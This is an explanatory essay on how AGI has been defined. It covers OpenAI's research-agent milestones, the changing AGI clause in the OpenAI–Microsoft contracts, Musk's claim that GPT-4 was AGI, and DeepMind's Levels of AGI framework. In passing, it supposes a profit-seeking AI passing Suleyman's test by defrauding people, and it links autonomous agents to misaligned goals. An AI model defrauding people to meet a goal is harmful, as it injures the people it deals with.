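Progress in seven months was fast, and proportionally faster on the longer tasks. It is harder to tell whether the figures confirm that OpenAI has its intern. The test was stricter than the definition because the agents had no help, which an intern may have, but more lenient because even the longer tasks take at most one working day, while the definition mentions a few days. OpenAI never specified what share of tasks an intern has to complete. Human interns would fail at some of them too, so a useful comparison would give them the same tasks.

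Agents' success rates vary widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The overall rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. If researchers divided their requests equally between these two kinds of task, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time. If monitoring made up four-fifths of requests, the same agents would succeed 68 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the trend. Such changes can also hide improvement, because people give harder jobs to agents they have come to trust.

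Outside checks would help, but they are getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the nonprofit evaluator METR conclude from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

The second goal, for March 2028, also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, an ability that success at delegated tasks doesn't measure. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. The staff it interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. They said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to generate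 key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Pachocki's description is more ambitious. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) quotes him as imagining "a whole research lab in a data center". Such a system would plausibly qualify as level five, since a laboratory is an organisation. It still might not satisfy the charter, because research is only a small part of paid work.

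Altman seems to think OpenAI can achieve AGI before it has an automated researcher. In August 2026 he told *TIME* that he expected OpenAI to declare internally by December that it had achieved AGI, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). The automated researcher is due fifteen months after that.

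## AGI as a contract term between OpenAI and Microsoft

If OpenAI declares internally that it has achieved AGI, as Altman predicted in August 2026, it will still owe Microsoft the same amount of money. A few years earlier, such a declaration could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's best technology. From 2019 until April 2026, the agreements between the two companies contained an AGI clause, under which reaching AGI would have changed what Microsoft was entitled to. The companies rewrote the clause several times.

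| Agreement | What AGI would have changed | Who decided | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not have covered it | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The charter's definition, almost word for word |
| 2023 | Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft had approved | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit for investors |
| October 2025 | Exclusivity, research rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Not public |
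| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | Nobody | None |

### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed capital for computing power, but it thought building a product to pay for it would change its focus. It decided instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to the announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

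The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to the news post *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, the contract excludes a collection of specialised programs, which the charter's plural allows. The change may have been only grammatical, but a court interpreting the contract could have taken it seriously.

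The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is just as vague in a contract, where the vagueness can be expensive. If OpenAI had declared a system AGI by measuring work in hours, Microsoft could have disputed the claim by measuring work in wages.

Under the companies' agreement, OpenAI's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and AGI would then fall outside Microsoft's "IP licenses and other commercial terms", according to OpenAI's description of its own structure, quoted in Fortune (2024). (IP is intellectual property, which here includes the models and the methods for making them.) The purpose was to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Giving the decision to a nonprofit's board made some sense, since the board's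 duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to investors. But the board was hardly neutral, because it also controlled a company that would be better off if it could sell its most valuable product without Microsoft.

It is less clear how much Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI's wording suggests that the clause excluded only the AGI system itself, so Microsoft could have kept using earlier models. Its Copilot assistants could have continued to run on the last model before AGI while OpenAI sold a better one to everyone else. Willison describes a broader clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, so Microsoft would have had to rebuild the assistants with another company's models. The narrower reading fits OpenAI's published words better, but it might not have protected Microsoft for long, because customers would soon have wanted the newer system.

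Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause at the time. People in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. The agreement otherwise gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. If the executives were sure AGI wouldn't arrive by then, they lost nothing by giving up the rights to it.

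### 2023: a profit threshold

AGI seemed less far-fetched after the release of ChatGPT. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second definition, "sufficient AGI", which The Information described from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to.

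OpenAI capped each investor's returns, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's cap was $92 billion in 2023, and the caps for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, totaled about $100 billion.

This is a strange definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a way to end a business relationship. Once OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay investors everything it had promised them, they would have little reason to complain if OpenAI kept that technology for its mission. Willison quotes a joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, who imagined OpenAI's board sending investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to work for the benefit of humanity.

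The board had less freedom than in 2019, because Microsoft had to approve the method for estimating the profits. But OpenAI didn't need to have earned them. The passage from The Information's reporting that Willison reproduces refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, and The Decoder's later, more detailed account states that actual profits weren't necessary. An early summary in The Decoder, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, gives the impression that they were.

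### Why profit is a poor test of AGI

Although the 2023 test was about ability, it is best understood as an effect definition that uses predicted effects in place of actual ones, rather than as a capability definition. Unlike a system's ability to translate Japanese, its ability to make money depends on what customers will pay, what competitors charge, how much electricity costs and what the law allows. The board would have had to forecast all of these to apply the test.

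The $100 billion profit threshold departs from OpenAI's charter because a narrow product could meet it without being anything like AGI. If a program could only design profitable drugs, and drug companies' payments for it brought OpenAI $20 billion in profit a year, it would meet the threshold in five years. Apple has made around $100 billion in profit in a single year, mostly by selling phones.

In 2025, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to Futurism's account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Such an agent wouldn't meet the charter's definition through programming skill alone, because programming is a small part of all paid work. But software is so valuable that an excellent coding agent could plausibly meet the profit test.

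A general system could also miss the threshold if OpenAI sold it cheaply. Suppose OpenAI has a system that does every office job better than people do, and earns a profit of $10 a month on each of 200 million subscribers. That is $24 billion a year, which would reach $100 billion in a little over four years. Then three competitors release equally good systems, and a price war cuts the profit to 50 cents a month per subscriber. OpenAI would now make $1.2 billion a year and need 83 years to reach $100 billion, even though its system is just as capable as before. If OpenAI gave the system away, as a nonprofit that wanted to benefit humanity might, it would make no profit and the system would never qualify.

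The test also requires a time limit, because almost any profitable product would bring in $100 billion eventually. In the example, a limit of five years would make the system AGI before the price war but not afterwards, while a limit of a century would make it AGI in both cases. The method Microsoft had to approve would presumably have set this limit, giving Microsoft considerable influence over the result.

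OpenAI was losing money in December 2024 and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. If its forecast had to allow for research costs, hiring more researchers could have moved the company further from AGI under the agreement's definition, even if they made its models better.

The threshold also depended on what OpenAI owed its investors. The maximum owed to Microsoft had risen above $92 billion by 2025, according to The Decoder. An AI system with expected profits just above the 2023 figure would have met the threshold in 2023 but not in 2025. Under a definition based on ability alone, new investment in OpenAI would not change whether a system qualified.

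It is uncertain whether a system also had to meet the charter's definition. The Decoder's early summary describes the profit requirement as an addition to a definition much like the charter's. If both conditions applied, a drug-design program would have failed because it couldn't do most valuable work, and the profit requirement would only have made the clause harder to trigger, by excluding general systems that weren't profitable enough. But the later summary describes sufficient AGI as a separate way for Microsoft's exclusive rights to end. In that case, the profit requirement would have made the clause easier to trigger, because a drug-design program would have been enough.

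### October 2025: an expert panel

By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, partly so it could sell shares to the public, and it needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld approval. It wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its access to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to keep the clause and pay Microsoft less than the 20 percent of revenue it was then sharing. Altman was suggesting that AGI was near, and Nadella was dismissing such talk as hype. As one compromise, the companies discussed replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence in the clause, which would have made it harder to trigger.

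The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to The Decoder, that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. This made the clause more threatening, because if OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2026, Microsoft might have lost access to the most advanced technology and been unable to build a replacement for four years.

The companies settled in October. Microsoft supported the restructuring, and AGI kept a smaller role in the contract. OpenAI set out the terms in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025):

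| Subject | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, including AGI models, with safety guardrails |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft and its cloud service, Azure | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030 at the latest | End when the panel verifies AGI |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Continue | End when the panel verifies AGI |
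| Computing limits on AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Apply | No longer apply |

The most important change for Microsoft was that it would no longer lose OpenAI's models when they became most valuable. It would still have lost its research rights if the panel confirmed AGI, but these covered OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, plus models intended only for research or internal use. They didn't cover the architecture and weights of other models or the code for running and fine-tuning them. Microsoft could therefore have kept using and adapting a model that OpenAI sold, but OpenAI would no longer have had to explain how to train the next one. If OpenAI had kept its AGI for internal use, Microsoft would apparently have had no right to it after the panel's verdict.

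OpenAI still had to declare AGI, but it could no longer decide alone, because an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, considered this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early on the basis of one impressive model.

The panel's role was to check a declaration by OpenAI, and the announced terms gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI and said nothing, the contract would have continued unchanged. This probably wasn't a serious flaw, because nearly all the changes AGI would have triggered favored OpenAI, so it was much more likely to declare too early than too late.

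A bigger problem was that the companies didn't disclose who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made it clear that they didn't share a definition or a timeline. An independent panel can prevent a company from judging its own work, but it still needs a definition. If one expert thinks AGI must have every human cognitive ability and another thinks it only needs to be able to do most paid work, they can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Unless the private contract was much more precise than the public announcement, the verdict would have depended largely on which experts were chosen.

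### 2026: the end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft's Azure. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) to reassure people about what this meant for Microsoft. They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that OpenAI would still share its revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged. The companies still didn't publish the definition, and it isn't known whether it included the 2023 profit threshold.

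Exactly two months later they changed the contract again. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) gives the new terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
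- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. People first inferred the end of the clause from those last five words. Willison took them as a declaration that the clause had ended, as did Foley (2026), a journalist who specialises in Microsoft, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) slightly more cautiously called them "an apparent reference" to the clause.

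The inference was a good one, with one gap. AGI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights, because Microsoft had none left, or the payments, because they now had a fixed final year. But under the October terms, a verdict that AGI had been reached would also have ended Microsoft's rights to research methods, and the April announcement doesn't mention those. On the public wording alone, AGI might still have affected those rights.

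Brockman's remarks in September make this unlikely, and they are the clearest public statement by an OpenAI leader that the clause is gone. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a reporter asked him whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

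It also changed what Brockman could say in public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that in the same briefing, when asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", and that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Six months earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether these remarks were a declaration and whether to expect a request to the panel. In September 2026 the remarks had no legal consequences, and Siegler could reasonably treat them as marketing.

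### What a declaration would have saved OpenAI

A simplified example shows roughly how much money depended on the clause. Suppose OpenAI has revenue of $50 billion a year and pays Microsoft the reported 20 percent, or $10 billion. At the start of 2028 it declares AGI, and the panel verifies the declaration the same day.

| Terms | Payments from 2028 to 2030 without AGI | Payments from 2028 to 2030 with AGI | Saving from the declaration |
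|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $30 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| April 2026, before the cap | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 |

The example assumes that revenue stays constant, OpenAI shares all of it at the same rate, and it pays each year's share in that year. But the October terms spread payments over a longer period, so OpenAI might still have been paying off earlier years' shares after 2028. The example also leaves out interest, tax and whatever OpenAI would have gained from the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights.

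At $10 billion a year, each month the panel took to rule on OpenAI's declaration would have brought Microsoft about $830 million. If the experts had spent a year testing and arguing about the results, which seems quite possible given the subject, a third of the saving would have disappeared.

Microsoft's loss would have been smaller than OpenAI's gain, because Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI. If the $30 billion had stayed in OpenAI and raised its value by the same amount, Microsoft's stake would have gained about $8 billion, leaving Microsoft about $22 billion worse off.

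The cap on OpenAI's payments under the April terms is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites. If the cap covers payments from the date of the new agreement, OpenAI would reach it after 3.8 years at $10 billion a year, and its payments would stop in February 2030 instead of at the end of that year. It would then pay about $21 billion from 2028 onwards instead of $30 billion. It would owe this whether or not it had built AGI, so the declaration would still save it nothing.

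The April deal wasn't necessarily bad for OpenAI, because the October terms gave no final year for the payments. If the panel had never verified AGI, OpenAI might have had to share its revenue for much longer. In the example, OpenAI pays more under the April terms if the panel would have verified AGI before February 2030, and less otherwise. Faster growth makes the April terms look better for OpenAI, because the company reaches the cap sooner. With revenue of $100 billion a year, it would reach the cap in less than two years.

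Both companies also gained certainty about what OpenAI would owe Microsoft. Before April, estimating that amount meant guessing when a panel of unnamed experts would decide that an undisclosed definition of AGI had been met. This was awkward to explain to investors, particularly for a company preparing to go public.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

The clause also gave outsiders a way to attack the partnership. On 29 February 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California court, accusing them of breaking a "founding agreement" to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and not for profit. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) also argued that OpenAI had already built AGI and let Microsoft have it.

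In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, one of its early language models. Musk argued that this licence covered only technology short of AGI, and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was AGI. If both claims were true, Microsoft had no right to GPT-4, even though it had built the model into its Office software. Musk added that OpenAI was developing another model, known as Q*, that was even more likely to count as AGI.

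Most of Musk's evidence about GPT-4 came from exams. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the GRE verbal test, and it had got 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. Musk also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This shows that GPT-4 had broad knowledge, but that is well short of the definition in the 2019 contract. A lawyer's job includes finding out what a client needs, negotiating, and keeping track of a case for months, and the bar exam tests none of these. GPT-4 couldn't do most jobs by itself, let alone better than people. The words "yet still incomplete" also count against Musk's conclusion, since an incomplete version of AGI might well be "pre-AGI" technology.

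Musk's case looks stronger under his own definition. His complaint described AGI as a general-purpose system with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 could write poems, explain tax law and correct computer code, so it arguably met this description. But his definition doesn't require autonomy or any particular standard of work, and Microsoft's licence depended on what OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed. Musk wasn't a party to their 2019 contract, which wasn't yet public.

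Musk acknowledged that it was up to OpenAI's board to determine when the company had attained AGI, and that the board hadn't done so, but he argued that it could no longer be trusted with the decision. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of its members then left. Musk alleged that Altman had chosen the new members with Microsoft's approval, and that they lacked the expertise to make an independent judgment about AGI.

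This was the more serious part of Musk's argument, because a clause that depends on the board's judgment offers little protection if a company with a stake in the decision can influence the board. Microsoft had an interest in a board that would never declare AGI, while OpenAI had an interest in one that would. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, also had an interest in the outcome.

OpenAI denied both that the founding agreement existed and that GPT-4 was AGI. In a memo to staff, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs but that people still did vastly more of the economy's work. His point about small tasks concerns capability, which fits the charter. The share of work people do is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was not AGI, because it also depends on how widely the system is used. Even if OpenAI had finished a perfect AGI, people would still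 have done nearly all the work the next day, since nobody would have had time to adopt it.

The court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, because Musk withdrew the case in June 2024. He filed a new one in federal court two months later, and its trial in spring 2026 made the 2019 contract public.

### Amazon's reported condition

AGI may also have become a condition in a contract between OpenAI and Amazon. Amazon said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to press reports, OpenAI would receive part of the money only if it achieved AGI or went public. The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the Microsoft clause, and Foley describes the planned investment without mentioning it.

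If the reports are right, reaching AGI would have required Amazon to put more money into OpenAI, whereas under the Microsoft clause it would have reduced what Microsoft, an existing investor, received from OpenAI. Under either arrangement, OpenAI would have had a reason to declare AGI early.

The alternative condition, a stock-market listing, makes this much less important. By June 2026 OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing, so it could probably get the money without anyone deciding whether it had built AGI. It is also much easier to agree on whether a company has listed its shares.

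## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to compare a machine with people. Two years later, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a panel to rule on whether OpenAI had built AGI, which would need a way to make that comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris and her seven coauthors all worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them was Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. Morris and her coauthors thought that a hundred AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give a hundred related but different answers.

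The Levels of AGI framework grades a system on two properties. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do to a given standard.

### Nine earlier definitions

Morris and colleagues first reviewed nine earlier attempts to define AGI or something close to it. Several depend on how much a machine resembles a person. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and has to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues object that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some versions of it. Searle's "strong AI" requires a machine to have a mind, but scientists have no agreed way to tell whether it does. Gubrud's definition requires AGI to match the brain in complexity and speed, which seems unnecessary, since today's language models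 work well without learning as humans do.

Other definitions concern ability but are not specific enough. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but didn't say which tasks or which people. The AI researcher Gary Marcus required intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human's, and proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues liked attaching tests to a definition, but doubted that passing these five would be enough. The cooking test also requires a robot, which most definitions don't. They found no fault with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition, which requires that a system can learn as broad a range of tasks as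 a human can.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any subject and do many kinds of task in many languages. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable. Suleyman proposed a much narrower test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The task is long and realistic, but a system that optimizes only for profit might pass by defrauding people.

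Morris and colleagues approve of the focus on performance in the charter's definition and think economic value could serve as a measure. But they say some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They concede that the market might reward these indirectly, since creative people sell books and emotional intelligence can help someone run a company.

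"Levels of AGI" also objects that OpenAI's charter seems to require deployment, because a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it. This objection is less convincing than the first. The charter requires systems to outperform humans at work, and researchers can test that before anyone buys the system, as OpenAI later did with GDPval. The objection applies better to definitions that depend on how many workers AI has replaced.

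Morris and colleagues also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant, because the company had written its definition three years earlier.

### Six principles

From this review Morris and colleagues drew six principles that they think any definition of AGI should follow.

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. AGI therefore doesn't have to think as people do, be conscious or have feelings. They consider a machine's capabilities easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for predicting its effects. They allow that research into the inner workings of AI models might make processes measurable too, and that future definitions might use such measurements.

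"Levels of AGI" also says that a definition should require both generality and performance. A chess program that beats everyone is not general, and a chatbot that attempts everything but often makes mistakes doesn't perform well enough.

The tasks should be cognitive and metacognitive. Physical skills would make a system more general, but Morris and colleagues don't require them, partly because robots lag behind other kinds of AI. They accept that a machine might still need a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks. They require metacognition because nobody can prepare a system for everything people will ask of it, so it has to be able to learn new skills and recognise when it needs help.

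"Levels of AGI" argues that a system that can do the required tasks to the required standard is AGI even if nobody has released it. If the definition required deployment, a legal ban or a decision to keep a dangerous system in the laboratory would prevent it from counting as AGI, although neither affects what it can do.

"Levels of AGI" recommends tests based on tasks that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Psychologists call this property ecological validity. This may mean giving up the convenience of tests that a computer can mark, and paying people to judge more open-ended work.

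Finally, a definition should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues modeled this on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which let regulators and engineers discuss a car that can drive itself on some roads without arguing about whether it is "really" autonomous. They wanted each stage to have its own tests, known risks and suitable ways of working with people.

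The principles about potential and real-life tasks can conflict. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, could produce excellent pictures for someone who knew how to write instructions for it, but most users didn't. Morris and colleagues rate it "expert" in theory and perhaps only "competent" in practice, and they want tests to approximate performance in practice. The principles are compatible if testers measure what ordinary users can get from a system, whether or not many people use it yet. But then a better user interface could raise a system's grade without any change to the model.

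### The grades

The framework applies the same grades of performance to narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and to general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples are those Morris and colleagues gave in 2023 and early 2024:

| Grade | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers whom software assigns to tasks, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
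| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
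| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A later revision of the paper renames the fourth grade from "virtuoso" to "exceptional" but keeps the same threshold. A general system at the fifth grade would be artificial superintelligence. It might have abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

The grades from "competent" upwards are much harder to reach than they may look, because they compare systems with skilled people. This also leaves a large gap between "emerging" and "competent". A system that drafts contracts far better than an untrained person but worse than the median lawyer is more than "somewhat better" than unskilled people, but it still isn't competent. It presumably has to count as emerging, so a general system could improve for years without changing grade.

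Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with the group their own levels specify. They justify rating DALL-E 2 "expert" by saying it makes better images than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and "expert" requires reaching the 90th percentile of those who can. On that reason alone, the system might be no better than "emerging."

The framework doesn't single out one grade as the arrival of AGI. Morris and colleagues consider "competent AGI" the closest match for many earlier definitions, including Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's, and think that reaching it might bring rapid social change. They match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to emerging AGI and the charter's to virtuoso AGI, but the second match is debatable. The charter requires virtuoso AGI only if "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly everyone who does the job. The phrase could also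 reasonably mean outperforming the median professional, and a system that did so at most jobs would only have to be competent.

### How many tasks are "most" tasks?

To grade a general system, testers have to combine its results on many tasks. Suppose they give an invented system ten tasks and find that it outperforms the following percentages of skilled adults:

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Translating a business letter | 99 |
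| Writing a computer program | 99 |
| Proving a theorem | 99 |
| Summarising a medical study | 99 |
| Answering a tax question | 99 |
| Editing an essay | 99 |
| Drafting a contract | 95 |
| Designing a poster | 92 |
| Learning to use unfamiliar software | 60 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 |

If the system has to reach a grade's threshold on most tasks, its grade depends on what "most" means:

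| Meaning of "most" | Tasks it must pass | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | Virtuoso |
| At least 80 percent | 8 | Expert |
| At least 90 percent | 9 | Competent |
| All of them | 10 | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues don't settle on one of these meanings. In one passage, they would give a system a grade if it meets that grade's standard on the majority of tasks, which would make this system virtuoso AGI. A few lines later, they expect the necessary share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100, because individual people are generally intelligent without doing everything well. They hesitate to adopt a rule such as 90 percent, which would put the same system two grades lower.

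"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether a system must pass certain tasks whatever its overall score. Since the paper calls metacognition a prerequisite for generality, it would be natural to require that a system know when to ask for help. The invented system would then be rated only "emerging", even if it were the world's best at the other nine tasks. That would be harsh but not absurd, because a system that drafts superb contracts but never notices when it lacks a vital fact would be risky to leave alone with a client.

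Testers could avoid much of the problem by publishing the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level, along with its overall grade. The hypothetical system reaches virtuoso level on 60 percent of the tasks, at least expert on 80 percent and at least competent on 90 percent. People can agree on those figures even if they disagree about what "most" means.

### Autonomy

Levels of AGI has a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and AI divide the work:

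| Level | Division of work | Example | General AI that would probably make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | None, since competent narrow AI is enough |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Emerging AGI |
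| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that runs itself | Virtuoso AGI |

(The word "expert" is unfortunately the name of both a grade of performance and a level of autonomy.)

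Better systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Morris and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself anywhere. People might turn off the automation for a driving lesson, a driving test or fun, and they might have to when extreme weather keeps the sensors from working. The right level can also vary with the stakes. A tourist might let a virtuoso translation system handle a whole conversation in a restaurant, while a foreign ministry might use the same system only to check its interpreters' work on a treaty.

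This is a major difference from the charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous. A system that could do nearly every cognitive task better than 99 percent of skilled adults would still be virtuoso AGI if its laboratory let it act only when a person approved each step. Whether it would be AGI under the charter depends on whether "highly autonomous" describes what the system could do or how the laboratory uses it.

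Separating the scales also makes risk easier to discuss. Morris and colleagues associate AI in the "consultant" role with people trusting it too much, the "expert" role with mass job losses, and fully autonomous agents with misaligned goals and concentrated power. Risk also depends on the performance level. Expert AGI would probably displace more workers than competent AGI, but it would make fewer mistakes.

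A less general AI system can be more autonomous than a more general one. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated both properties on scales from zero to five. They gave Waymo's self-driving cars a four for autonomy and a two for generality. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could use a computer, a three for each.

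Morris and colleagues were forecasting when fully autonomous agents would succeed. As a forecast of when people would start using agents, it would look wrong, because OpenAI's researchers were leaving agents to work for hours at a time by the summer of 2026, although hardly anyone would have called those agents virtuosos at most tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two-thirds of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which suggests that people have been granting autonomy earlier than Morris and colleagues would recommend.

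### Where the chatbots stood

In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Bard in the lowest grade of general AI, emerging AGI. The paper's January 2024 update added Google's Gemini to that grade. These models could reach higher grades on particular tasks. The best were already competent at writing short essays and simple programs, for example, but not at a wide enough range of tasks to earn a higher grade overall.

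Later sources mostly repeat this placement. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, systems from around 2024 reach only the emerging grade. METR also lists ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI in a summary of the framework. Neither source tested newer models against the percentiles. The revised paper cites research from 2025 and still states that no general system has reached the expert grade or higher. But it also keeps old examples such as DALL-E 2, so it isn't good evidence that the grades were reassessed.

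When Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, it said that AGI was close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Its own researchers had already classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI under their 2023 framework, so the company must have meant a higher level, though the remark doesn't show which one.

The emerging grade now looks too low for the best systems on many tasks. Judges in GDPval preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to that of experienced professionals in 60 percent of comparisons, and newer models are stronger. This win rate doesn't translate exactly into a percentile, because the professionals may not be typical of their occupations. But a system only "somewhat better than" an unskilled person seems unlikely to win that often.

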